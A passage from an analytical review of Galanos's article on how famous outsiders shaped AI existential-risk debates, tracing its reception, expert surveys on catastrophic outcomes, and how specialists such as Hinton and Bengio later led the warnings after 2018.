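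The claim that AI researchers were absent is weaker for the official inquiries, and weaker still by the end of the period. AI researchers and developers gave evidence to the Lords committee, where they said that the public viewed their field too negatively and blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting.

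## How has the paper been received, and does its argument hold after 2018?

Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, had counted 32 citations of the article by January 2026, a modest number given how much people have written about AI and extinction since 2023. No sustained critique of the article seems to have appeared.

Galanos's own thesis contains the fullest use of the article. In it, Galanos groups the article with Kerr, Barry and Kelleher's study as work on how hype and promises affected AI's revival, and repeatedly cites the article for the commentators' statements and for the shortage of practitioners behind the 2016 policy documents.

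In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk. They share several of Galanos's complaints, including that Musk, Bostrom and other influential figures have brought alarmist claims into scientific debate, but they do not cite Galanos's article. This may be partly because they searched two databases for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", whereas Galanos's title has "existential threat". They also ask whether the predicted futures are plausible, a question Galanos had left aside.

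The idea has spread further through Galanos's talks and through hype studies, a young field that examines how exaggerated expectations form and what effects they have. Galanos helped to organise the field's first international conference in September 2025, for which more than 400 people registered.

### How Galanos developed the idea

In the thesis, Galanos adds that frightening publicity may have helped AI. Galanos draws on a marketing study by Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), who found that bad publicity can raise sales by making people aware of a product, especially one they hardly knew. By analogy, people who warned that AI might end humanity were also telling investors and officials that AI was powerful and close at hand.

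The analogy is loose, and Galanos says that the thesis's theory depends little on it. AI was not an unknown product, since films had featured it for decades, although few people had heard of the neural networks behind its revival. Investment did rise in the years of the warnings. One market research firm forecast that revenue from AI systems would reach $12.5 billion in 2017, up 59% in a year. But better technology could have both attracted the investors and alarmed the commentators.

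The thesis also contains more direct evidence that a commentator's words had an effect. In 2017 Google was close to winning a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify targets in drone footage. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who had started ImageNet and now held a senior AI post at Google Cloud, welcomed the deal in an email to colleagues but urged them to keep AI out of the publicity, partly because the press was already primed: "You probably heard Elon Musk and his comment about AI causing WW3." The email is useful evidence of influence because it records a specialist changing her advice partly in response to a famous outsider. It does not show that fear of extinction changed policy, since her advice concerned publicity and Musk's comment was about war between countries rather than runaway machines.

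In the thesis, Galanos also softens the article's judgement of the commentators, writing that Hawking, Musk and Tegmark were not completely ignorant of scientific work on AI. They spoke after AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had published bold books, and while the roboticist David Hanson was promoting his plans for intelligent robots. If so, the famous outsiders were partly repeating what specialists had told the public, and specialists share responsibility for the result.

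Other passages are harsher than the article. Galanos writes that AI specialists can now use their expertise to protect their funders' audience from "an imaginary enemy and created threat". By calling the enemy "imaginary", Galanos takes a side on whether the danger is real.

Two conference talks followed up the policy half of the article. In Utrecht in June 2022, Galanos asked why so few AI practitioners take part in AI policy. The talk in Reykjavik a year later was subtitled "How Dystopian Thinking in the Press Triggered Utopian Thinking in Policy". The article describes fear passing from the press to government, while the subtitle describes fear in the press producing hope in government. This could happen if officials respond to stories about dangerous machines by promising safe and ethical AI.

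Galanos made a larger change in the 2024 lectures by using the social construction of technology, an approach within STS which holds that different groups give a technology different meanings until one meaning prevails. In Galanos's account, the competing groups range from "singularitarians", who expect machines to overtake us, to "job-displacementarians", who worry about work. Galanos also divides AI specialists, previously treated as a single missing group, into two camps: symbolic researchers, who represent knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, and connectionists, who build neural networks. Symbolic researchers remembered the AI winters, often criticised talk of existential risk, and saw connectionism as advanced statistics. Connectionists had long avoided the label "AI" for fear of raising expectations they could not meet, and took it up again once their methods succeeded.

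This improves on the article because it explains why specialists might respond differently to the same warning, but it does not predict individual opinions well. Russell, whose reputation does not rest on neural networks, is among the most worried, and LeCun, who helped invent them, is among the least.

Galanos most recently stated the idea as a formula. The title of the Oslo talk of 16 September 2026 began "Hype = Exponential Expectations x Expanding Expertise". Taken literally, the multiplication sign means that hype needs both a wild forecast and a trusted speaker. It seems right that a dull forecast causes no hype, even when a trusted speaker makes it. But the need for a trusted speaker is doubtful, since anonymous forecasts and market reports can also spread widely. It also matters whose expertise has to expand, because by 2026 the best-known people warning about AI had spent their careers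 building it.

### Did specialists disagree with the warnings?

Some specialists did speak publicly at the time, but the press could still make the story about Musk. The Register's *Robot overlords?* (2016) reported a symposium at which Jérôme Pesenti, who had worked on IBM's Watson system, said the technology was "two steps behind PR". His reported complaint was about overselling, but the editors presented it as an answer to Musk, with the line "Get a hold of yourself, Elon Musk" under the headline.

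Other specialists objected that the warnings drew attention to the wrong problem. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six black people among some 8,500 at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. She wrote afterwards that she was not worried about machines taking over the world, but "about groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community." This is a disagreement about priorities, and someone could share her worry and still think that extinction is possible.

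Some specialists also went further than the outsiders. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that the singularity was "just 30 years away". The magazine that reported this called him the father of AI, but Galanos points out in the thesis that Schmidhuber was born eight years after the field got its name.

Individual examples cannot show what most specialists believed, so surveys matter. In the summary of a lecture, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) promised to explain why Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "based on suspicious data in terms of expertise". The summary does not identify the data, but the obvious candidate is a survey that Bostrom conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 and used in the book. They asked four groups how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence would be if it arrived.

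| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% |

Galanos's suspicion has a solid basis. People who travel to a conference about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, probably think it is achievable and important, and they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Leading AI researchers supplied 29. The AGI group was also the most pessimistic, so it raised the overall average, which was 18%.

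But the survey doesn't show that leading researchers dismissed the danger. Those who replied gave an average chance of 8% to an outcome the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe, which is a high figure for something so terrible. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, only ten years later than the AGI group's. Bostrom also printed the groups' dates separately in his book, so a careful reader could see the difference. The low response is a bigger problem, because 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not answer, and they may have been the ones who thought the questions silly.

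AI Impacts, a research group, later ran much larger surveys, including one in 2023 of more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites its best-known result. When asked to suppose that AI would come to outperform humans at every task, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, while the rest put it lower. So by 2023, the profession neither rejected the warnings of 2014 as fantasy nor held them as its settled view. Opinions may have changed since then because AI has advanced so much.

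It is also unclear how much thought respondents gave their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many highly skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The researcher behind the survey thinks that scepticism about AI risk could itself be catastrophic, and a sceptic might reply that people can reasonably ignore a literature whose premises they reject. Still, the finding weakens the case for settling the matter by polling people who build AI, because technical skill does not make someone an expert in risk.

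### When the specialists began to warn

On 27 March 2019, a week before Galanos's article appeared in print, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Newspapers called them the "godfathers of AI", and the field now had celebrities of its own.

Two of the three became prominent for warning about AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, and Bengio said that year that he saw a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. Also in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* names Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the company heads Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, an American congressman and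 a former president of Estonia.

This limits the article's central claim to its period. People who understand the technology are no longer absent from the debate about existential threat, since they now lead it. Their entry did not produce agreement, as LeCun continued to disagree with his fellow prizewinners. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded to the statement as if it were the shared view of experts, passing over deep divisions among them. On this account, political leaders often defer to an "AI expert community" that mixes computer scientists with technology executives and think-tank researchers. That seems closer to the situation the article describes, in which officials trust a speaker's standing without asking what it is based on.

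Galanos has since tried to apply the paper's argument to newer warnings about AI. In *Critical Data & AI Lecture Series #9*, Galanos discusses Hinton's "influential pivot" back to the label "AI" and Hinton's role as a media commentator on existential risk. Galanos thinks the pivot helped make neural networks synonymous with AI, and so helped shape the EU's AI Act, which regulates systems according to the risks they pose. But Hinton's warnings could have affected only the later negotiations over the Act, not its original design, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before he left Google.

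Hinton is also difficult to classify using the concept of the expanding expert. If he is a specialist, then the specialists have joined the debate, as Galanos recommended, and many of them have repeated Hawking's warning. If he is an expanding expert, because his prestige comes from designing neural networks and he now makes forecasts about society, then so is almost anyone who discusses AI's long-run effects, and bringing more AI researchers into policymaking would not solve the problem. In his summary, Galanos calls Hinton a commentator and does not choose between these options. The second fits better with the idea that expertise comes from experience, but it gives up the contrast between outsiders and specialists on which the article depends.

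Some critics of existential-risk warnings have already dropped that contrast. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) groups Hinton with Bostrom among those who warn about AGI, and treats their fears as "wishful worries" that draw attention away from present harms. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes much the same complaints about Russell's book on AI as about Bostrom's, including that both take too narrow a view of human thinking. These objections would apply whatever the speaker's training, so if they are sound, Hawking's lack of programming ability never mattered very much.

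The warnings' influence on officials is easier to document after 2018 than before. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's words about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Her wording identifies its source, whereas the Parliament's 2016 draft gave no source for its clause about the survival of the species. Bareis and colleagues also report that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is clearly the kind of expert involvement Galanos had asked governments for, but it did not calm the discussion as some might have expected. Bareis and colleagues cite it as an example of the existential-risk narrative gaining political power.

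### Famous outsiders after 2018

Prestigious commentators remained part of the debate after specialists joined it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and Musk was again among the best-known supporters. That year Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote about the dangers of what he called "God-like AI" and then chaired the British government's taskforce on advanced AI models. He knew the field, having invested in AI companies and followed their work closely. But his appointment suggests that an entrepreneur with a striking phrase could still gain a place in government, which supports the article's account of how people gain authority on AI.

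Musk now fits the account less well. In 2023 he founded xAI, which develops its own AI models while he continues to call AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports his explanation that the race would happen with or without him. The suspicion in the thesis that in 2014 he was preparing an excuse to invest looks stronger in hindsight, though he would have behaved the same way if he sincerely believed his explanation. He now employs AI researchers and competes with other laboratories, so his authority on AI no longer rests only on his prestige from rockets and cars. His financial interest is now a better reason to be cautious about his remarks than his lack of training.

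AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* is mainly about that interest. It argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm their products already do, a trick that even the nuclear industry never tried. This may be true of some executives, but it explains Hinton poorly, since he gave up a job at Google to issue his warning.

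In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. So did Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and some headlines named the royal couple first. The press still prefers a famous name, as Galanos found, but nobody took Prince Harry for an authority on machine learning. He was using his fame to publicise a warning that specialists had already made, much as Hawking had done for Russell's views in *The Independent* in 2014.

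By then some editors were asking specialists directly. In the same month, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave five experts' answers. Snoswell thought that any existential risk lay in human decisions, not in the code. Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence, answered yes, because leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities. A reader who trusted both as experts on how AI systems work would still have had to choose between their answers.
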